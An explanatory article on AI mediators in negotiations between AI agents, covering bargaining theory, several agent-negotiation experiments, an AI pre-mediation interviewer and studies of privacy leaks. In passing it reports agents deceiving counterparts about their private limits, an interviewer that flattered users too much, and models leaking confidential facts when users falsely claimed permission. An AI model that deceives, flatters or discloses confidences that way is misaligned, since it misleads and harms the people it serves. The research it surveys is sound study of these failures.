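# AI mediators in negotiation and conflict among AI agents

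## What a mediator does and why negotiations fail without one

An AI mediator is a language model that helps the parties to a negotiation or dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one. The parties are people or AI agents with their own interests. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by sending messages and taking actions, often on behalf of a person or company. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). When both sides delegate the bargaining to agents, there may be no person in the conversation if it breaks down.

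Suppose two agents are haggling over a used espresso machine. One acts for a café owner who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The other acts for a restaurant that is closing and would take $700 rather than keep looking for a buyer. The seller's agent asks for $1,200. The buyer's agent offers $500, then raises its offer to $650 and says the café can't afford more. The seller's agent calls the offer insulting and the talks end, even though both sides would have accepted any price between $700 and $1,000.

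A third model could have helped at several points. It could have asked each agent in confidence for its true limit and found that the limits overlap. It could have learned that the café needs the machine by Friday and that the restaurant can deliver early at little cost. It could have written a proposal, or brought the agents back from trading insults to discussing terms. If the café feared paying for a machine that never arrived, a third party could have held the money until delivery.

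### The terms of a deal

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept, here $1,000 for the café and $700 for the restaurant. Each limit is private information, known to one party but not the other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the source of the café owner's two figures, explains that the buyer's agent needs the ceiling to decide when to accept, counter or leave, but the seller's agent could use it to work out how much more to demand.

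What a party gains from a deal is the distance between the deal and its reservation value. Total gains are the sum over all parties, compared with no agreement. At any price between $700 and $1,000 the total is $300, and the price settles only who gets how much of it. To score the balance as well as the size of a deal, researchers often multiply the parties' gains together, which gives the Nash product. Erdogan and colleagues rescale it for a single sale at price p, with a buyer who values the good at v and a seller whose cost is c:

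4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

The score is 1 when the two sides split the gains equally and 0 when they fail to agree. For the espresso machine, a price of $850 scores 1 and $950 scores 0.56.

When two sides negotiate only over price, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Adding a second issue can let both gain. Suppose delivery by Friday is worth $120 to the café and costs the restaurant $30. Including it in the deal creates another $90, which the two can share by adjusting the price. Integrative potential is the extent to which parties can both gain by trading issues that they value differently. An impasse is a negotiation or dispute that ends without agreement, so the parties get none of these gains.

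| Outcome | Café's gain | Restaurant's gain | Total gains | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $850, ordinary delivery | $150 | $150 | $300 | 22,500 |
| $950, ordinary delivery | $50 | $250 | $300 | 12,500 |
| $925, delivery by Friday | $195 | $195 | $390 | 38,025 |
| Impasse | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A mediator might find the $925 deal and propose it, but either side could still refuse. An arbitrator would hear both sides and set a price that both had to accept. An arbitrator therefore needs to know each side's limit more accurately than a mediator does. If it misjudges the café's limit and orders a price of $1,050, the café ends up worse off than if it had walked away, whereas the café would refuse that price if a mediator proposed it.

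An acting mediator is somewhere between the two, since it chooses actions, but only for parties that delegate their decisions to it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes one in a simulated marketplace. At the start of a session, the agents propose designs for the mediator and vote on them. Each design specifies what the mediator does when both partners in a trade delegate to it and when only one does. In every round, each agent then chooses whether to delegate each of its trades. When both partners delegate, the mediator applies the agreed rule and neither can back out. The mediator charges no fee, so an agent that delegates gives up only the chance to cheat.

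### Why rational parties fail to agree

The lost espresso deal is puzzling if both agents are competent, and political scientists have long been puzzled by war for the same reason. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the problem with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each player's reservation value is therefore the expected value of fighting, 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30. Any division that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

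In general, let p be the first side's chance of winning, and let a and b be the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side minds risk, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so such a deal exists as long as fighting costs anything. The reasoning doesn't depend on the parties being states, and Fearon notes that it parallels work on why people go to court when they could settle.

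Fearon defends two explanations for why the parties miss the deal. He grants that an indivisible issue could in principle be a third, but he finds this less convincing because the parties can usually divide such an issue by using side payments or linking it to other issues.

One reason negotiations fail is that a party has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the restaurant's agent believes the café's limit is equally likely to be $800 or $1,000, and it can name one final price. If the café accepts any price up to its limit, asking $800 always works and gains the restaurant $100. Asking $1,000 works half the time and gains $300 when it does, for an average of $150, so a rational seller asks $1,000. When the café's limit is really $800, the two sides miss a deal worth $100 in total, though neither has made a mistake. Powell (2006) describes the same trade-off between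 states, where the more one offers, the more likely the other is to accept.

The café's agent can't solve this problem by stating its limit. If the seller dropped its price on hearing "$800", a buyer with a limit of $1,000 would write "$800" too. The seller's agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the statement and keeps its price. Fearon proved a version of this result for states. When a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement changes neither the demand that follows nor the risk of war (he sets aside cases in which the side making the demand picks it at random). His historical example is July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the warnings had little effect because the German secretary of state already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

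A statement still carries weight if making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not make, or if the parties will meet often enough to have a reputation to protect. Fearon also cites work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which talk that requires no sacrifice changes the terms of trade by signaling a serious wish to negotiate.

The other reason negotiations fail is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep its promise. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. Both know this, so neither has anything left to disclose. They would gladly agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can rely on it. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because whoever is betrayed first is killed and cannot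 retaliate.

The $100 game shows how this destroys a bargain. Suppose the player who attacks first wins 75% of the time instead of 50%. A surprise attack is now worth $75 − $20 = $55, so each player needs more than $55 to keep the peace, and $100 is not enough for both. Some divisions are still better for both players than an even fight, but under any of them at least one player gains by attacking first. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare between states and that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals than eliminate it.

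Between AI agents, the problem can be as simple as who goes first. If a café buying a machine from a restaurant pays up front, the restaurant may keep the machine; if the restaurant ships first, the café may keep the money. With no courts and no future dealings, this is a social dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. More conversation doesn't help, because promises don't change the incentive to defect, but enforcement does. The simulated marketplace in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* offers binding contracts, under which an agent that cheats pays its victim twice the value of one traded unit.

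Talk alone is clearly enough when each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, and the two only need to know that they agree. Fearon regards this as a coordination problem that communication should easily solve. Most disputes are harder. A mediator that can only talk can do little about a commitment problem. It has a better chance when the problem is private information, provided that the parties have less reason to mislead the mediator than to mislead each other.

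### How AI agents bargain on their own

Fearon assumes that the parties calculate perfectly, but AI agents also make simple errors. Three experiments without a mediator give an idea of how much is lost in such negotiations and why.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the friendliest of the three. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, without human approval at any stage. In the market whose trades the employees later honored, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4, the midpoint of a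 scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other).

That is good evidence that agents can close deals, but weaker evidence that they find most of the deals worth making, because the count doesn't show how many unsold items had a willing buyer. The traders were also colleagues with small sums at stake, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive.

Anthropic ran parallel markets in which some employees were represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. People whose agent bargains badly may not notice, so complaints don't reliably show where a mediator would help.

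Impasses were far more common when people designed agents to beat one another. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other in each round, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Overall, three in ten ended without a deal. The agents reached agreement in 75% of negotiations over a used table and 68% of those over a used chair. In the two scenarios with several issues to trade, they agreed on 69% of employment contracts and 63% of rental contracts.

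Agents that participants had told to be warm reached more deals and earned more points overall, but fewer per deal. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but reached impasse more often. MIT Sloan describes one agent, "The Art of the Deal", that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. Its opponents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports a limit to the finding suggested by Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, which is that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly the other side behaves. Another agent claimed value successfully by tricking its opponents into revealing their private limits.

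All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but the third experiment suggests that the model's age doesn't explain the impasses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over a supply contract. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment within ten rounds. The buyer knew whether demand would be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The paper compares the results with a Bayesian benchmark, in which two ideal bargainers update their beliefs after every offer and respond as well as possible. The results below come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself.

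| Bargainers | Agreements | Share of maximum total gains | Average rounds | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Older baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 6.5% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | none |

GPT-4o-mini, one of the three baseline models, had by far the highest share of deals that lost money for one side, at 36.2%, although the instructions told agents to refuse such terms. Yet at least nine in ten of its negotiations must have ended in a deal, because only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations failed. In the competition, the same model reached an impasse 30% of the time. The competition's scenarios and the instructions that people wrote in order to win are more likely than the model itself to explain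 the higher rate.

Failed talks were also a minor part of what the supply-chain agents lost. The agents fell about 4.6 percentage points short of the benchmark. Agreements that were acceptable to both sides but had poor terms accounted for 63% of that gap, failed negotiations for 24%, and loss-making deals for 12%. Private information also affected the offers. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, which was about midway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both. Buyers with high demand had a motive to look like buyers with low demand, and Liang and Xu classified an average of 13.8% of their turns as attempts to do so, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low. The extra rounds reduce the gains only if delay is costly. With the delay costs assigned in the experiment, the agents kept 66.2% of the maximum gains, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

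People may bargain no better than AI agents. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Google DeepMind compared 216 people with several language models in the same bargaining games, and the two groups achieved similar total gains.

Newer models still miss some of the possible gains when a deal has several parts. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents swap two kinds of resource. Each agent knew which kind the other preferred, but not by how much. GPT-6 Sol agents realized 97.7% of the possible total gains, Claude Sonnet 5 agents 72.1% and GPT-6 Luna agents 68.9%. Telling both sides the exact values helped some models and hurt others.

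A mediator can address these failures in five ways. It can question each party privately (private elicitation), combine what several parties have told it without revealing it to the others (information pooling), and draft proposals that the parties would not have thought of or dared to make. It can also steer a conversation away from an impasse and, as an acting mediator, carry out the bargain for parties who delegate their decision to it.

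## Asking each side in private

The café's agent has good reason to hide its $1,000 limit from the restaurant's agent. Erdogan and colleagues measured how much a negotiator can lose by revealing such a limit. They had two copies of the same model bargain over a single good, and in the shortest version one side named a price that the other could only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 68.8% of the total gains in the deals they closed when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when they knew exactly what the good was worth to the buyer. Longer conversations reduced this advantage for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7% in talks of up to six messages.

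A mediator has no stake in the price, so the café risks less by telling it the same figure. The café also has something to gain, because if the restaurant confides its limit too, the mediator can work out whether a deal is possible.

Limits are the most sensitive thing a mediator asks about, but they show only whether a deal is possible. To find a good deal, the mediator also needs each party's priorities, such as how much the café would pay for early delivery, and facts, such as the café's Friday deadline, which neither agent mentioned while haggling. Facts can also explain a demand. A café that refuses to pay more than $650 may only be short of cash this month, in which case installments would help more than a lower price.

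### An AI interviewer for people in a dispute

Human mediators often ask these questions before the parties meet, in a stage called pre-mediation, but many skip it. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases. Their system interviews one party and writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session. Its four modules all run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

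The dialogue module talks to the party. It builds rapport and asks about preferences and boundaries, then asks which issues matter most and where the party could compromise. Later it asks how the others might see the dispute, how the party handles disagreement, how ready it feels and what relationship it wants to keep. Its instructions limit it to three short sentences at a time, generally with one question, and forbid it to offer solutions. It mentions that it is an AI only if the party asks.

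A separate prediction module reads each new message along with the earlier conversation and rates the party from 1 to 5 on eleven scales. Three cover the importance of each issue in the dispute, and the rest cover attitudes such as frustration, trust in the mediator and concern for the relationship. The module gives a reason for each rating, and the dialogue module adapts its questions accordingly. None of the scales measures the party's reservation value, so the system learns about limits only from what the party says about its boundaries.

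Before the party sees a message, a critic module approves it or sends it back with a reason. It rejects messages that are too long, ask two questions at once or repeat an earlier question, and it objects if the conversation is about to skip an issue. Bergen and Kraus made the critic separate because models that review their own work tend to reinforce their mistakes.

Finally, the summary module writes a one-page report that ranks the party's priorities, separates firm demands from flexible ones, and suggests opening questions and possible compromises. The published prompts include no instruction to ask which answers the mediator may repeat to the other side, so the human mediator would still have to find out.

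### What the interviews achieved

Bergen and Kraus tested the system on students who each played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. The other two roommates were fictional, and their preferences, which the AI was not given, left room for trades. One wanted strict quiet hours and guests only once a week, while the other cared about noise mainly during exams and was happy to have guests several days a week. One preferred to clean the bathroom and the other the kitchen.

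In the first study, 20 students talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional human mediator. In the second, 22 students talked to a revised version of the AI. All of them rated their own attitudes just before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant.

| Students' rating of their own | AI, first version | Human mediators | AI, revised version |
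|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | +0.67* | +0.64* | +0.41 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all | +0.80* | +0.73* | +0.41 |
| Confidence in negotiating | +0.34 | +0.91* | +0.73* |
| Readiness to stay true to their principles | +0.47* | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| Readiness to handle frustration | +0.60* | +0.45 | not reported |

Bergen and Kraus call the first version broadly comparable to the human mediators. The averages fit that description, but the tests only compare each group's ratings before and after the conversation. They don't compare the AI with the humans, so a sizable difference could have gone unnoticed. The groups may also be smaller than they appear. The AI group's final trust ratings average 3.47, which is possible with 15 whole-number ratings but not with 20. All of that group's averages fit 15 respondents, and the human group's fit 11, which suggests that some students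 left questions unanswered.

The AI most clearly outperformed the human mediators at inferring what students cared about and how they felt. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the humans. Its estimates improved as the conversation went on. Bergen and Kraus don't report how well a fixed guess would have done, such as rating everything a 4, so it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the interview. The task was also easier than a real mediator's, because the system already had the list of issues and only had to rate them.

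The first version agreed with people too readily. Affirmation appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators', and students often commented that it was too positive. The critic rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each affirming message seemed harmless on its own. After talking to the AI, students rated the three issues slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points, while students who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. If that difference is real, it is a problem for a mediator, because a party that cares more about every issue after a private meeting has less to trade.

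For the second study, Bergen and Kraus prompted the dialogue module to challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the critic stricter, and it intervened on 22.2% of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. Better prompts can evidently make the AI less flattering, but Bergen and Kraus don't report whether students also became more flexible about the issues. Trust rose less than in the first study, and the rise was no longer significant, perhaps because people enjoy being agreed with.

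All the ratings in the table are self-reports made minutes after the conversation. No one negotiated afterward, and no human mediator used the reports, so the studies can't show whether the interviews lead to better deals. The AI also couldn't have found a trade on its own, because it interviewed only one side and a trade depends on what the other sides want.

### Structured questions

An older approach replaces the open conversation with a series of precise questions to each side. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) describes a software mediator that can ask a party how much a particular deal is worth to it (a value query) or only which of two deals it prefers (a comparison query). The mediator continues until it finds a Pareto-optimal deal, in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

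Suppose the café and the restaurant are close to agreeing on $850 with ordinary delivery. The mediator asks each of them privately whether it would prefer $900 with delivery by Friday. The café says yes because it would pay $50 more for something worth $120 to it. The restaurant also says yes because it would receive $50 more for something that costs it $30. The mediator can now discard the $850 deal. The café's gain rises from $150 to $220 and the restaurant's from $150 to $170, although neither has disclosed its limit or said how much early delivery is worth or costs.

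The mediator was lucky with the price. Both sides would have accepted any increase between $30 and $120, but the café would have declined a price of $980, and the mediator would have had to try again. Value queries would have revealed the $120 and the $30 directly, but they would have required a more sensitive answer from each side.

The same logic works for longer lists. In an example from Robu and Klein, two parties each rank eight possible deals. The mediator goes down the first party's ranking and keeps a deal only if the second party likes it better than every deal kept so far. This leaves three of the eight. The mediator can't tell from comparisons alone which of the three is best overall, because comparisons don't show how much each party gains. With value queries, the mediator can choose the deal with the largest total gains.

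The number of possible deals grows very quickly with the number of issues, and twenty yes-or-no issues allow more than a million combinations. Robu and Klein shorten the search by dividing the issues into clusters that affect each other only through a few linking issues. Suppose one issue links a cluster of four to a cluster of three. The mediator sets the linking issue to "yes", finds the best combination within each cluster, and then repeats the search with "no". This takes 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48 evaluations, whereas checking every combination of all eight issues would take 2⁸ = 256.

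In simulations with 50 issues, the mediator still needed about 61,000 value queries on average when a few issues had most of the links between issues, and about 807,000 when the links were random. It needed at least four times as many queries if it asked for comparisons instead of values. An AI agent with a formula for its preferences could answer that many, but a person could not. The mediator also needs a complete list of issues, and a map of which ones interact, before it asks anything.

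An open conversation can uncover a deadline that nobody had listed, but it can't rule out a better trade. A language model could interview each side first, then use a few comparisons to check the most promising trades. Neither method by itself would catch a party that gives false answers.

### How well language models keep secrets

A party that expects the mediator to repeat its answers has little reason to confide in it. Researchers have mostly measured leaks by AI assistants and coordinators rather than neutral mediators, but some of their tests resemble a mediator's job.

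*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models as coordinators that collect confidential answers from several people, such as an HR coordinator asking about salary expectations. Without privacy instructions, the models leaked between 6% and 20% of what they should have kept confidential. When an agent made arrangements between its own user and another person, it leaked between 21% and 30% of the user's private items. Both ranges include hints as well as outright disclosures.

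Instructions on how to rephrase sensitive facts made the second problem worse. The agents disclosed fewer facts outright but hinted at subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned. An agent might say that its user had "some health considerations" instead of just suggesting a restaurant. In a negotiation, a hint can do as much damage as revealing an exact figure. If the mediator tells the restaurant that the café has some flexibility, the restaurant will hold out for more.

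A mediator that talks to each side separately also has to withstand repeated questions. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models a private session with each of several simulated users, some of whom pretended to have permission to see restricted information. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who did have permission. A mediator that cautious would be of little use, since it has to act on what it learns. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, so a model can protect private information and still be useful.

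An AI mediator may find it hardest to keep the secrets that matter most in a negotiation. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent everyone's information and had it pick out the facts needed for a workplace decision, with strict instructions to protect privacy. On average, eight models included 36.8% of the items they should have left out, counting an item if it appeared in any of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 19.3%. The agent was writing notes for itself, so the figures measure poor judgment about what to use, not actual disclosures.

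Gupta and colleagues also sorted GPT-5.6 Sol's errors by type. The model almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it included 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that made someone unavailable for a meeting. It also included 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. This is a problem for mediators, because nearly everything a party confides about its limits and priorities is relevant to the deal.

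Two other studies suggest keeping the conversations separate and short. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a note on what to keep private and had them answer a question for either one colleague or a whole group. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 9.9% of one-to-one replies and 23.5% of group replies, while GPT-5.5 did so in 14.2% and 26.7%. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found that leaks between two agents increased by as much as threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six. They tested only Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, which are small by current standards, and average leak rates were low, from about 1% to 5%.

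Developers can reduce leaks, but their models usually then perform worse at the task. With strict privacy instructions, both leading models that Ruzzetti and colleagues tested leaked in about 9% of group replies, but their answers became less useful. GPT-5.5's share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. Gupta and colleagues added a separate privacy check to a single agent. With the best check, the rate of wrongly included items was about 6%, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a check, but the agent gathered only 77.9% of the facts it needed, down from 97.0%.

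A mediator's proposals can reveal what one side said in private, even if the mediator never repeats it. If the restaurant knows that the mediator proposes only prices both sides can accept, a proposal of $925 reveals that the café can pay at least that much.

### Separating private questions from the rest of mediation

None of these studies isolates the effect of private questioning on a negotiation. Bergen and Kraus studied the questioning but ran no negotiation afterward. Erdogan and colleagues ran negotiations, some with a mediator, but supplied the parties' values in the instructions, so the mediator had no need to ask. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator, which measures the combined effect of everything the mediator did. To isolate private questioning, an experimenter would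 have to keep the mediator and the questions the same, and have some pairs answer in private and others in front of each other.

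## Telling the mediator what the parties do not tell each other

After questioning both sides in private, a mediator can combine what it has learned. It can match the café's Friday deadline with the restaurant's ability to deliver early and find a trade that neither agent could see.

AI agents are bad at pooling information, even when none of them has a reason to hide anything. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each model in a group knows only some of the facts the group needs. Across 15 models, groups reached the right answer 30.1% of the time, while single models that had all the facts reached it 80.7% of the time. The groups settled too early on what everyone already knew, because the models didn't consider what others might know but had not yet said.

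Negotiators have a reason to hide information, since the figures that help the other side find good deals also help it demand more. Erdogan and colleagues measured both effects by running the same markets with different amounts of information. They then gave the information to a mediator instead of the negotiators.

### A trading game

Two agents, A and B, each own some units of two resources, X and Y. Both can see who owns what, but each knows only its own value for a unit of each resource. They take turns sending messages, starting with A, up to a total of eight, and each can make up to three offers. If they don't agree on a swap, both keep what they have.

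An agent's gain is the value it places on what it receives minus the value it places on what it gives up:

gA = vA · (tB − tA)

gB = vB · (tA − tB)

Here tA and tB list how much of each resource A and B hand over, and vA and vB list what one unit of each resource is worth to A and to B. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

The rules that Erdogan and colleagues used to build their markets produce this one, among others:

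| | Units of X owned | Units of Y owned | Value of one X | Value of one Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 60 | 40 |

Each agent mostly owns what the other wants. When one X moves from A to B, A loses 10 and B gains 60, a net gain of 50. When one Y moves from B to A, B loses 40 and A gains 90, also a net gain of 50. The total gain is therefore highest when the agents swap 4 X for 4 Y. A then gains 4 × 90 − 4 × 10 = 320 and B gains 4 × 60 − 4 × 40 = 80, for a total of 400.

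B can gain more by demanding 4 X for only 1 Y. Its gain rises to 240 − 40 = 200, while A's falls to 90 − 40 = 50 and the total falls to 250. A might still accept, since 50 is better than nothing. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extraction opportunity, a chance for one agent to gain more through a trade that shrinks the total but still leaves the other better off than no trade. A has a much smaller one. By offering 3 X instead of 4 for B's 4 Y, A would raise its gain from 320 to 330 and cut B's from 80 to 20.

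The experiment used 90 markets. A had the greater extraction opportunity in 30, B had it in another 30, and the two were equal in the rest. Each of ten models played every market against a copy of itself at three levels of information. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also knew which resource the other agent preferred, so B would know that A preferred Y to X. At the highest level, it knew the other agent's exact values, so B would know that A valued X at 10 and Y at 90.

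### What exact values change

B can find the best trade in this market without knowing exact values. If it knows that A prefers Y, it can tell that swapping equal quantities benefits both, and that a larger swap benefits both more. A full swap of this kind produces the highest total gains in all 90 markets.

However, B can't work out from the ranking alone how much it can demand. Asking for 4 X in return for 1 Y works when A values each X at 10 and each Y at 90, because A gives up 40, receives 90 and still gains 50. If the values were 45 and 55, A would give up 180 to receive 55, so it would refuse and B would have wasted one of its few offers. B can make the demand with much more confidence if it knows the exact values.

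For several models, this second effect outweighed any help in finding trades. The table shows total gains as a share of the maximum for four of the ten models.

| Model | Other side's ranking | Other side's exact values | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | +13.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | +10.1 |

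Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, and Grok 4.3 did better. In the table, the two models that did worse were already close to the maximum with rankings alone, so exact values could hardly improve their proposals. The two that did better had been missing good trades.

Erdogan and colleagues also compared the final deals with the best offer that either agent made during the negotiation. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both the final deals and the best offers improved. For many of the other models, the gap between the best offer and the final result widened, which means that one agent had proposed a better trade that the two didn't agree to.

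Part of the explanation is a rise in what the paper calls extractive counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain but reduce the total compared with the previous offer. In the markets where B had more to extract, GPT-6 Sol agents made an average of 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5% of it. But a rise in these counteroffers doesn't always reduce total gains. GPT-6 Luna agents made more of them in every group of markets when they had exact values, and their total gains still rose.

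The instructions probably encouraged the hard bargaining. Each agent's sole objective was to get the greatest possible value for itself. It was not supposed to aim for equal gains or accept an offer merely because it was profitable. Agents with exact values also had to calculate the other side's gain from every serious candidate. An agent acting for a café that wants to keep its supplier happy might bargain less hard with the same information. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the error margins cover differences between markets but not how much a model's behavior varies when it repeats the same market.

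The effect also occurs when different models trade with each other. When GPT-5.1 traded with Gemini 3.7 Flash, exact values lowered total gains by 9.6 percentage points in both groups of markets with unequal extraction opportunities. When Claude Sonnet 5 traded with Grok 4.3, exact values raised total gains by 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the group.

### Prices, auctions and larger trades

When agents haggle over the price of a single good, knowing each other's exact limits can secure a deal but make it lopsided. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agents agreed 80% of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and every time when they knew each other's limits. But the average Nash score of their agreements, which is 1 for an even split, fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The best offers in these talks scored 0.97 on average, so the agents had found fairer prices than the ones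 they agreed on. The same information helped GPT-6 Sol, whose average score, counting failed talks as 0, rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

Exact values also prevented some mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would lose it money in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit, and in 5 of 90 when it knew that a profitable price existed. It never did so when it knew both sides' exact limits, although it needed only its own limit to avoid this mistake.

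The largest losses came in auctions, where nobody could revise an offer. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values the good at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask 80, and they lose a trade worth 50. When traders knew exact values instead of rankings of the buyers and of the sellers, Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Gains fell for nine of the ten models. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and they could have produced more than 99% of the maximum gains if every pair had traded.

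Giving the information to only one side isn't a good compromise. In a further test with four models, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only buyers were given exact values, and a larger share when only sellers were. A mediator that tells only one party what it has learned can therefore shift the deal in that party's favor, even if everything it says is true.

Withholding exact values from the negotiators seems better for many models when there are only two resources, which is an easy problem. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number to ten, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol's results barely changed. GPT-5.1 achieved 63.8% of the maximum with rankings and 80.4% with exact values. With ten resources, some transfers reduce the total, and swapping everything each side has in abundance achieves only 43% to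 72% of the maximum.

Conversation can make up for some of the missing detail. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised total gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they already had exact values, the longer talks added only 2.8 points. Both this test and the one with ten resources used markets in which B had more to extract. What agents tell each other may be false, though, and a complicated deal may need more detail than they are willing to share.

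### Giving the exact values to a mediator

A mediator offers a way to use the detail without giving the negotiators information they could use against each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models on the 30 two-resource markets in which B had the greater extraction opportunity. They added a third copy of the same model as the mediator and instructed it to maximize the two agents' total gains. The mediator proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

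In the worked market, a mediator with exact values should propose 4 X for 4 Y. B gains 80, much less than the 200 it might have demanded from A directly. But B can't make a counteroffer, so it must choose between 80 and nothing.

The mediator came close to the maximum total gains when it had exact values. In direct talk, by contrast, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. Direct talk also beat the mediator when only rankings were disclosed and when nothing was disclosed. Erdogan and colleagues explain that agents who talk can learn from each other's offers and replies, while the mediator has to base its proposal on what it knows at the start.

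That explanation is convincing when the mediator knows nothing about the parties' preferences, but less so when it has both rankings, which are enough to work out that a full swap benefits both sides. The mediator's weaker results with rankings may therefore reflect poor reasoning more than missing information. The main experiments ran the models at low reasoning effort, and a mediator that reasoned for longer might narrow the gap.

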